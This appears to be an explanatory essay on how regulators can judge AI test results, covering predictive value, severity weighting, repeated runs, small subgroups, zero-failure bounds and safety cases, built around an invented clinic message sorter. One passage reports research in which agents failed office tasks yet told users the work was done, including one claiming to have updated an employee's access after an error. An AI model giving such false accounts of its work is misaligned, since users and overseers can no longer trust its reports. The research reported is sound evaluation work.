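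positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

With sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 98%, the result depends only on prevalence.

| Prevalence | Share of positive answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

When evaluators add cases of a disease to a test suite, the disease becomes more common in the suite than in the clinic, and a positive predictive value calculated from the suite will be too high for the clinic. Prevalence ranged from 0.2% to 59.5% among the tuberculosis test sets that Walston and colleagues list. Software with 98% sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 9% at the lowest prevalence and 99% at the highest.

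The IDx-DR trial shows the same effect. In the trial, 24% of participants had the disease, and 173 of the software's 238 positive results (73%) were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 48% of positive results would be correct in a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease.

A worse system can even have a higher pass rate. If 1% of messages are emergencies, a program that never marks anything as an emergency is right 99% of the time on that question. It misses every patient in danger but still scores higher than the sorter.

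A low predictive value is not always a reason to refuse approval. In the example, a nurse who rereads the 296 marked messages will find 98 of the 100 emergencies without first reading the other 9,704. Two false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if the only consequence is a second reading. The same ratio would be much harder to defend if every alarm led to a biopsy, or if alarms were so frequent that staff began to ignore them. A regulator therefore needs sensitivity and specificity separately, an estimate of prevalence where the system will be used, and a description of what happens after a positive answer.

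Even then, the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across settings. They may differ, because a hospital that treats advanced disease sees cases that are easier to recognise than those in a screening programme.

### Equal pass rates, unequal harm

A pass rate, like McNemar's test, counts every failure equally. The next table compares three hypothetical message sorters that each fail on 40 of 2,000 messages and so pass 98%. An analyst calculates a severity-weighted score by multiplying the number of errors of each type by a weight that represents the harm of that type, then adding up the results.

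| Type of error | Weight | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency marked as routine | 100 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Same-day case marked as routine | 10 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Answer too cautious | 1 | 8 | 10 | 32 |
| All failures | | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Severity-weighted score | | 508 | 2,110 | 652 |

Dividing each score by 2,000 gives the expected harm per message. With these weights, system B does about four times as much harm as system A, although both have the same pass rate.

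The weights are a value judgement, and they can change the ranking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a much flatter scale to score AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It weights each rule violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, so the worst violation counts for only four times as much as the mildest. With those weights, the systems in the table score 19 (A), 27.5 (B) and 15 (C), so C now ranks best and A second.

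Testing cannot settle which set of weights is right. If the lower two weights stay at 10 and 1, the choice between A and C depends on whether a missed emergency is more than 64 times as bad as an overcautious answer. Patients, doctors and the clinic's insurer might disagree about that. A developer who sets the weights after seeing the results can choose which system wins, so the regulator should fix the weights beforehand or ask for results under a range of them. Some conclusions hold despite such disagreement. For example, System B is worse than C under any weights that treat both kinds of undue delay as worse than excessive caution.

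Severity-weighted scores share a weakness with pass rates because they are also averages. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits the mildest kind in 4% of tasks. The researchers therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar approach for banks and other financial firms, with a separate minimum for each measure set before testing begins. For the message sorter, a regulator could set a maximum rate of missed emergencies that applies however well the system does on other measures.

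The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on office tasks such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, and checked both the resulting database records and the agents' replies. In one test, an employee asked for permission to edit records in an internal application. The software returned an error, but the agent told the employee it had updated his access. Across 12 models, about 81% of the failed attempts had changed some record and ended with a reply that gave no sign of unfinished work. An evaluator who read only the replies might have passed many of these attempts.

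### Running the same case again

A generative system's answers can vary, so one run of a test suite is only a sample of its behaviour. Researchers measure the variation with pass^k, the probability that a system passes the same case in all k runs. If the system passes a given case with probability p, and the runs are independent, it passes all k runs with probability p^k. The evaluator calculates this for each case and averages the results.

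Developers also report a measure with an almost identical name, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with more attempts, whereas pass^k falls. The next table shows both for three hypothetical systems that each pass 98% of cases on a single run.

| Pattern of failure | One run | All five runs pass | At least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 98% of the time | 98% | 90.4% | Almost 100% |
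| 96% of cases always pass, 4% pass half the time | 98% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| The same 2% of cases always fail | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An evaluator can tell these patterns apart by running the suite twice and counting how many cases fail both times. In the invented dossier, each run would produce about 40 failures. If every case fails at random 2% of the time, the two runs will share fewer than one failure on average, whereas if the same cases fail every time, the runs will share all 40.

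A patient who sends one message has, on average, a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer under all three patterns, but the pattern affects what anyone can do about the failures. If the same cases always fail, the developer can describe them, and the clinic can send such messages to a nurse. If the system fails at random, a list of failure modes is much less useful, because the next failures will be on other messages. The clinic could instead run the system three times on each message and refer any disagreement to a person. Repeated runs don't help with fixed failures, because the system will give the same wrong answer every time.

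Early results showed that real agents lie between the extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced pass^k in 2024 tested GPT-4o, a model from that year, on customer-service tasks for a shop. It passed 61% of tasks on one run and 25% on all eight. If every run of every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 2% of tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also notes that real results often differ from what independence would predict, so evaluators have to measure pass^k rather than calculate it from a single pass rate.

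Li and colleagues ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The results for three of those models show how much a single-run figure can leave out.

| Model | Average pass rate on one run | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

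GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass rate, but Astra completed 231 tasks on every attempt, more than three times as many as Kimi-K3. Li and colleagues put pass^20 at 47% for Astra and 18% for Kimi-K3. These figures are slightly higher than the table implies because their formula gives some credit to tasks with only a few failures. A company that could identify the 231 tasks in advance might safely give them to Astra. Kimi-K3 was more likely to succeed at least once on any given task, but that is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt.

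Some of the variation may come from the separate program that played the customer or employee in each conversation, since its replies could differ between runs, or from technical errors, which Li and colleagues counted as failures. Rabanser and colleagues also found low consistency when they ran 15 models five times on each task in two other sets. They ran most of the models at the least random setting, so deliberate randomness was not the main cause. Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only a little. One of their two sets had only 26 tasks, because the rest of the original 50 contained errors.

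Medical tests often grade answers on a scale, where the equivalent measure is worst-of-k scoring. The evaluator runs each case k times, keeps the lowest score, and averages these scores over all cases. Suppose a chatbot scores 90 out of 100 on nine of ten attempts at a question and 30 on the other. Its average is 84. If the evaluator draws five of the ten attempts at random, the bad one has an even chance of being among them, so the expected worst-of-five score is 60. The worst-of-ten score is 30. A worst-of-k result therefore means little unless the evaluator also states k.

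HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance was a third lower. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

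Later medical tests also use repeated runs. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents that work in patients' electronic records. It runs each task three times and estimates the probability that all three runs succeed. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies worst-of-k scoring to ten attempts at each of 74 dental cases.

Worst-of-k scores can exaggerate the problem when the grading is unreliable. In HealthBench, a language model decides whether an answer meets the physicians' criteria. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check in which scores changed between grading runs even though the answers stayed the same. Taking the lowest of several scores picks out the harshest grading as well as the worst answer, so a perfectly consistent chatbot could appear to get worse as k increased. Evaluators can measure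 this effect by grading the same answers several times.

### Small groups and chance differences

The main objection to finer reporting is that dividing a suite often enough produces groups too small to judge, some of which will look bad by chance. For example, the hip-fracture model missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures. A 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on them runs from roughly 76% to 96%, so the model might be nearly as good on subtle fractures as on the rest, or far worse.

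The more groups an analyst compares, the more likely it is that at least one will have a high failure rate by chance. Suppose an analyst divides the 2,000 messages into 20 groups of 100, and the system's true failure rate is 2% in every group. Each group has about a 5% chance of containing five or more failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 65%. A critic could then report a group with a failure rate of at least 5%, more than twice the average, even though the true rate is the same in every group. The analyst would probably also find two or three groups with no failures, which a developer could advertise.

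Statisticians handle this with a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold by the number of groups. With 20 groups, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and a group of 100 messages would need eight failures to count as significant. The correction makes false alarms rare, but it also makes real problems hard to find. A group with a true failure rate of 6%, three times the average, would have only about a one in four chance of reaching eight failures. If the regulator treats every group with fewer than eight failures as safe, the correction will harm patients more than the false alarms would have.

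The 6% failure rate in the invented dossier does not depend on such choices. If the true failure rate were 2%, the company would expect eight failures among the 400 rare and hazardous messages. It found 24, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. The group was large enough to judge because the company had planned for it before testing.

Walston and colleagues also argue that a group can be a tiny share of the test suite and still give a clear result if it contains enough cases. They estimate that measuring 90% sensitivity for tuberculosis to within about five percentage points requires 139 infected patients in each group. At 10% prevalence, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women, so 14 of the 21 tuberculosis data sets they examined were probably too small to compare the sexes. They offer the calculation as an illustration, and the number would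 change with the disease or the precision required.

Repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of cases. Twenty runs on 38 fractures give 760 results, but they still describe only 38 patients. For the same reason, Li and colleagues treat the 20 runs of a task as one cluster when they calculate margins of error.

A regulator can reduce the problem by asking the developer to name the important groups before the test and set a minimum number of test cases for each. If a group has too few cases, the report should give the raw counts and state that performance in that group is unknown. Even a perfect result may be weak evidence. If the system passes on all 50 messages from patients with a rare disease, its true failure rate in that group could still be almost 6%.

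Naming groups in advance depends on what experts think of beforehand, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discuss, and a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains only by reading through the errors. But nobody who reads through errors can be sure of having found every pattern, especially in rare cases. The two methods work best together. The developer reports the results for the named groups as firm, with a correction if there are many groups, and treats any pattern found later as a suspicion to check on new cases. In the example with 20 groups, a fresh sample of 400 messages from the suspect group would usually distinguish a true failure rate of 6% from one of 2%.

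Even when a gap is well established, the regulator has to decide how much it matters. Every system and every doctor does worst on some group of cases. Subtle fractures are presumably harder for radiologists too, and a model that finds 90% of them might be better than the people it would assist. Those who favour approval on good test results can therefore accept subgroup reporting and ask regulators to compare the system with current practice in each group. For the invented dossier, the clinic's staff would have to judge the same 400 rare and hazardous messages. If they failed on 10% of them, the software's 6% failure rate would count in its favour.

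## The view that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

A suite of 2,000 messages can show that the sorter fails on roughly 2% of them, but it is far too small to show that a more dangerous error, such as telling a patient with a heart attack to wait, happens less than once in 10,000 messages. People who hold this view accept test results as evidence, but not for the lowest failure rates that developers want to claim. The argument predates modern AI and comes mainly from research on software for aircraft and nuclear plants.

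### The margin of error around 40 failures

Suppose that the 2,000 messages are independent, meaning that a failure on one does not make a failure on another more likely, and that the sorter fails on each with the same probability p. The number of failures in n cases then follows the binomial distribution:

probability of exactly k failures = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

If the company repeated the test on fresh messages, the observed failure rate r would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In samples this large, r falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is the set of all values of p that are within that distance of the observed rate:

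|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With r = 0.02 and n = 2,000, they are 0.0147 and 0.0271, which correspond to pass rates of about 98.5% and 97.3%.

The interval's upper failure rate of 2.7% is slightly higher than the dossier's confidence bound of 2.6% because the interval splits the 5% risk of error between two sides, while the bound puts it all on one. The bound is one-sided because a regulator mainly worries that the system is worse than it looks. Both figures apply to the suite's mix of messages, not the clinic's.

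The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of cases, so the company would need 100 times as many messages, or 200,000, to make it ten times narrower.

### Cases that resemble one another

Test cases are often related. Suppose the company had started from 200 real messages and reworded each nine times, giving 200 groups of ten. A system that fails on one version will often fail on the others, so the ten results in a group provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

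Statisticians use the within-cluster correlation to measure how closely the results in a group of test cases are related. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the cases always pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 and an average failure rate of 2%, a system that fails on one message has about a 31% chance of failing on another in the same group.

The effect on the margin of error follows from the variance of a group's total. Ten independent results would have a total variance of 10 × p(1 − p). When they are correlated, each result also shares 0.3 of its variance with each of its nine companions, so the total is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. In general, for groups of m cases with correlation ρ,

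effective sample size = number of cases ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

The company's 2,000 messages give about as much information as 540 unrelated ones (2,000 ÷ 3.7). Putting 540 into the earlier formula widens the interval for the pass rate to between about 96.4% and 98.9%, although the company still reports 98%.

A regulator can check for this by counting the groups the failures came from. If the 40 failures were independent, they would fall in about 37 of the 200 groups. With a correlation of 0.3, a standard model for grouped data predicts about 17. Cases that share a failure mode can still be independent, however. If the company had drawn every message separately at random, 20 failures with a symptom late in the message would still be 20 independent failures.

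### What a test without failures shows

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough cases to make a lucky clean run unlikely:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n must be at least roughly 3 ÷ p. A single failure increases the number of tests needed by more than half.

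| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good system can easily fail to meet this standard. If the limit is 0.1% and the system's true failure rate is 0.05%, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, the developer must either build a system much better than the limit or run many more cases.

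### Aircraft and driverless cars

The best-known target in safety engineering comes from civil aviation, where a critical system should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why such a strict target is reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

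The zero-failure rule requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure to demonstrate the target. One aircraft flying continuously would need roughly 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand would need 340 years.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

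Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would have to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Measuring the rate of more frequent events, such as minor injuries, takes far fewer miles, but a car that causes fewer injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths.

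### Two papers from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini, two researchers in software reliability, asked what evidence could justify trust in the most critical software. They start from the premise that software fails because of mistakes in its design. A mechanical engineer can make a beam stronger than necessary, because the load is a known source of stress and a beam that bears a heavy load will bear a light one. Programs lack this continuity and fail on particular combinations of inputs, which may look no more demanding than others.

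The two researchers prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for T hours without failure has a probability of

T ÷ (T + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give even odds that the program will last another 1,000, and odds of about one in 1,000 that it will last another million. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion clean hours of testing.

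Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, since the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. That was less than a fourfold increase, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A bad repair can also add a new fault, which only further testing would reveal.

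A developer's good record is weak evidence too. If n earlier projects all succeeded, an observer who began with no view should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next project fails is still one in 12. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product itself. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but in their judgement not one close to one failure in a billion hours. Even if engineers built a system that reliable, they would not know it until after a very long period of use.

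Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA, reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. They consider a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

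In their paper, Butler and Finelli mainly criticize a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write separate versions of a program that then vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Hardware engineers multiply probabilities this way when components have separate power supplies and casings. But Butler and Finelli object that programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people may make the same mistake. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

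Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no shared failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Neither paper rules out using tests to support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make many errors, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk of an operation. The objection becomes serious when a developer claims that fatal errors are almost impossible.

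In the later article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, and say that the limit depends on the system, the budget and the available evidence. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but they argue that other doubts matter more in such tests, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that scores the answers is correct.

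### Test results inside a safety case

Test results can still form part of a safety case, even if testing alone isn't enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, the evidence consists of facts such as test results, and the argument gives the reasons why those facts support the claim. The paper lists seven families of evidence. Test results belong to one of them, and the others include expert judgement, formal methods, comparisons with other systems and data from use.

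The main claim in a safety case for the message sorter might be that the clinic can use the sorter without unacceptable risk to patients, and more limited claims would support that claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sorter misses at most 5% of emergencies | Test results with a confidence bound |
| A nurse rereads every message marked as routine within an hour | Staffing plan and audit |
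| The test messages resemble those the clinic receives | Comparison with a sample of real messages |
| The clinic runs the version that the company tested | Version records |
| Staff will notice if performance falls | Monitoring plan and drills |

The nurse is there so that the sorter does not have to be almost perfect. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same approach in the British nuclear industry, where guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant needed separate safety mechanisms to reach a lower overall risk.

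The second safeguard helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the sorter misses 5% of emergencies and a nurse would miss 10%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of emergencies would get past both. But if the same confusing messages mislead both, as many as 5% could get past both, and the nurse's rereading would catch nothing the sorter had missed. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) recommends assuming the worst case unless there is evidence of independence. The clinic could measure the overlap by mixing emergencies that the sorter had missed into a nurse's ordinary work.

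Lee and colleagues also explain why safety cases are harder to build for AI than for older technology. Unlike conventional software, which engineers write to a specification, an AI model has many abilities that its developers discover after training it. A company may also build its product on another firm's model and have no control over changes to it. Some of the evidence that Littlewood and Strigini found insufficient for ordinary programs may therefore be even weaker for AI, such as evidence that a product makes only small, well-understood changes to a trusted design.

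A weak argument can also go unnoticed among the many documents in a safety case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that developers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. This can happen even when an industry has a numerical target. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure excluded software faults, and the industry's software standard, DO-178, set no failure rate because its drafters trusted no method of estimating one. The standard relied on good development practice instead, and Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice alone falls far short of the assurance needed.

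IEC 61508, a later international standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part recommends statistical testing, while another acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Fixing the tolerable rate before the test

Several proposals from 2026 aim to make numerical claims about AI more rigorous by setting the limit first, but they differ on who should set it.

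In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) have a public authority first set the highest tolerable failure rate and the range of inputs on which the system must meet it. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which also involves accepting some accidents in return for other benefits. The developer then tests the system without needing access to its internal workings, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's maximum.

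The second stage uses existing methods called RoMA and gRoMA. The tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies slightly altered with glare or noise. For each copy, the tester records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen level of confidence, even if none did in the test. gRoMA averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages.

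The bell curve is meant to avoid waiting for rare failures, but a curve that fits most of the scores may be wrong about the extremes. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for a language model were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values on one test. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of that size is more than a million times as large as a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

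They illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but offer no measured results. Hoeffding's inequality makes such a limit very expensive. The number of inputs needed for a margin of error d at 99% confidence is

n = ln(100) ÷ (2d²).

For a margin of one in a billion, that comes to about 2.3 billion billion inputs, while the zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion at the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. Their method also starts only from inputs the model already gets right, so it measures how easily small changes spoil a correct answer. A regulator would still need an ordinary test to learn how often the message sorter is wrong on unchanged inputs.

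Under Srivastava's framework, R-BED, each organisation must set its own limit before running the test, based on its tolerance for risk. Each claim then receives one of four statuses. It is supported if the upper confidence bound is no higher than the limit and the evidence is otherwise adequate, refuted if the evidence shows a violation of a required condition, and unresolved if the evidence is too weak to decide. The fourth status is for claims that do not apply.

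In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-service agent must not complete refunds above a set amount, and its failure rate in a small pilot must not exceed 10%. Testers try to force an excessive refund 25 times and never succeed. The claim that the agent meets the limit is still unresolved, because the failure rate could be as high as 13.7%. After the company adds a separate check on refunds, testers make 60 attempts without success. This lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6.0%, so the claim is supported.

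R-BED does not let an organisation treat an unresolved claim as safe. If the claim concerns a serious harm, full deployment has to wait. A limited trial may go ahead, but only with a safeguard shown to block that harm. The refund agent stays in a trial on 5% of customer requests even after the second test, because nobody has evidence from actual use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

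The invented dossier shows how much a claim's status can depend on the method of calculation. Suppose the limit for the message sorter had been 3%. If the messages are treated as independent, the upper end of the interval is 2.7% and the claim is supported. If they are treated as 200 groups of related messages, the upper end rises to 3.6% and the claim is unresolved, even though the sorter's answers are the same. The organisation should therefore fix the method of calculation as well as the limit. Srivastava's example uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which takes 36 trials without a failure to rule out a 10% failure rate, compared with 29 for a one-sided bound.

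In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* by Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), the people who commission a system agree on the minimum performance. One of their examples is a requirement to catch at least 98% of fraudulent card payments. The evaluator then estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test results and recalculating the score each time. An index compares the system's lead over the minimum with the uncertainty:

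index = (average score − required minimum) ÷ (average score − lower end of interval).

An index below 1 is unacceptable. If the minimum for the message sorter were 97%, the intervals calculated earlier would give an index of about 1.4 for independent messages and 0.6 for related ones. Bootstrapping is weak when a test contains no failures, because every new sample also has a perfect score. The estimated uncertainty is therefore zero, whether the evaluator ran 29 cases or 2,995.

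These proposals prevent a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results or presenting a lack of failures as proof of safety, but they do not reduce the testing needed to show that a system meets a very low limit. R-BED has not been validated in practice, as Srivastava acknowledges, and all the figures for the refund agent are invented.

### Ways to manage with fewer tests

Defenders of testing reply that the zero-failure rule is wasteful because it assumes that the evaluator picks cases at random, runs them at normal speed and knows nothing about the system beforehand. Changing any of these conditions can reduce the amount of testing needed, but each change requires an assumption that the test cannot check.

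Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in actual use, then correcting for the difference. The evaluator multiplies each failure by a weight equal to that kind of case's share of actual use divided by its share of the test suite. Suppose 90% of the clinic's messages are common variations, 9% are unusual and 1% are rare and hazardous.

| Part of the suite | Share of suite | Share of use | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
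|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common variations | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 4 | 9.0 |
| Unusual but expected cases | 40% | 9% | 0.225 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Rare and hazardous cases | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Whole suite | | | | 40 | 12.9 |

The estimated failure rate in use is 12.9 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.65%. More than two-thirds of the estimate comes from the four failures among common messages, so it is quite uncertain.

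The method saves much more when the aim is to rule out a dangerous error. If the sorter handles 299 hazardous messages without making that error, its error rate on such messages is below 1%. Since hazardous messages make up 1% of use, the error affects fewer than one in 10,000 messages overall. Showing the same with a random sample would take nearly 30,000 messages without the error. The saving depends on knowing that the share is 1% and that the error happens only on messages the company recognised as hazardous. If the true share is 3%, the bound is three times too low.

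Accelerated testing means running cases faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli accept that it can work for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating their one-in-a-billion target would take over a million years for a flight computer handling ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a system handling one a day. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answer may take longer than producing it.

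The message sorter has that second problem. To show that an error occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 messages, the company needs about 300,000 test cases without an error. A computer could run them in a little over eight hours, but three physicians who each spent a minute on every message to supply the reference standard would need 15,000 hours in total. The company could generate messages whose correct answers it already knew, but then it would have to assume that they were as difficult as real ones. Even a small error rate in the reference standard would ruin the test. If the standard were wrong on one message in 1,000, about 300 of the recorded answers would be wrong.

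Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior knowledge while assuming as little as possible about it. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, and existing evidence makes it 90% sure that the rate is no more than one in 10,000. Many patterns of belief fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. It puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After n clean cases, the odds that the system meets the limit are

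(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × [(1 − 0.0001) ÷ (1 − 0.001)]^n.

The regulator needs 830 cases without a failure to be 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1). The zero-failure rule requires 2,995, although its 95% describes how often the procedure is right, not a degree of belief. If the regulator were initially only 50% sure, it would need 3,270 cases, so the method would not reduce testing.

The 90% confidence has to come from evidence other than the test. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer relying only on its track record would need eight earlier systems that had all met the one-in-10,000 standard. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that just one of them met it would have taken nearly 30,000 cases without a failure. The method also helps little in aviation. A regulator who was already 90% sure that a flight computer was ten times better than the one-in-a-billion target would still need about 830 million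 hours without a failure.

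## The view that failures must be explained before approval

Testing cannot rule out very rare failures at a reasonable cost, so a regulator who wants more assurance has to look for other evidence. People who hold this view want the developer to explain why the system fails. In 20 of the 40 failures in the invented dossier, the sorter misses an urgent symptom that the patient mentions late in a long message about something else. They would have the regulator withhold approval until the company could show what in the system or its training data causes these misses.

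### Description, prediction and cause

A description of a failure mode is a statement of what the failures have in common. A prediction is a rule for identifying, before anyone knows the right answer, which new cases the system will probably get wrong. A cause is whatever in the data, the model or the surrounding software produces the failure. For software that reads scans, "it fails on blurred images" is a description, and a blur score above which it usually fails is a prediction. The cause might be a training set without blurred images.

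The company has already described its 20 failures. Suppose it searches the whole suite and finds 100 messages that fit the description, of which the sorter passed 80. The regulator learns that the sorter fails on 20% of such messages and can require a warning in the instructions. But the clinic's staff can't use the description to decide which messages to check, because they would have to read each one to find out whether it has an urgent symptom near the end.

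Predicting which messages the sorter will get wrong requires a feature that a computer can check in advance, such as length. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 messages are longer than 400 words, and they include 18 of the 40 failures. If the clinic sends these long messages to a nurse instead, the sorter handles the remaining 1,880 with 22 failures, and its failure rate falls from 2% to about 1.2%. The regulator could make this a condition of approval without anyone knowing why the sorter fails more often on long messages.

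Now suppose engineers find that the company's software causes failures by cutting every message off at 400 words before the model reads it. The problem is wider than the description suggested, because the sorter would also miss a drug dose that came after the cut. The two failures in shorter messages must have another cause. The company can remove the limit, and the regulator can confirm the repair by inspecting the code and running a few long messages.

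The cause might have been different. If the model learned from messages in which patients nearly always put their main complaint first, it may give too little weight to whatever comes later. Removing the length limit would then not fix the failures, and some short messages would be at risk too. The description and the prediction fit both causes equally well, so the company could not work out from them what to repair.

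### Why supporters want causes

Suppose the company retrains the model on several hundred long messages without looking for a cause, and the sorter then passes all 20. The retraining may have removed the weakness, or it may only have taught the model to handle messages that resemble those 20. To show by testing alone that the failure rate on long messages is now below 1%, the sorter would have to handle 299 new ones without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of long message the company had thought to include.

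Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) generalize this point to regulation in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that regulators need a causal theory to choose test cases and to extend the results to new ones. Their model of a good test is the car crash test. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, offers no such theory, because a model may use any correlation it finds in its training data.

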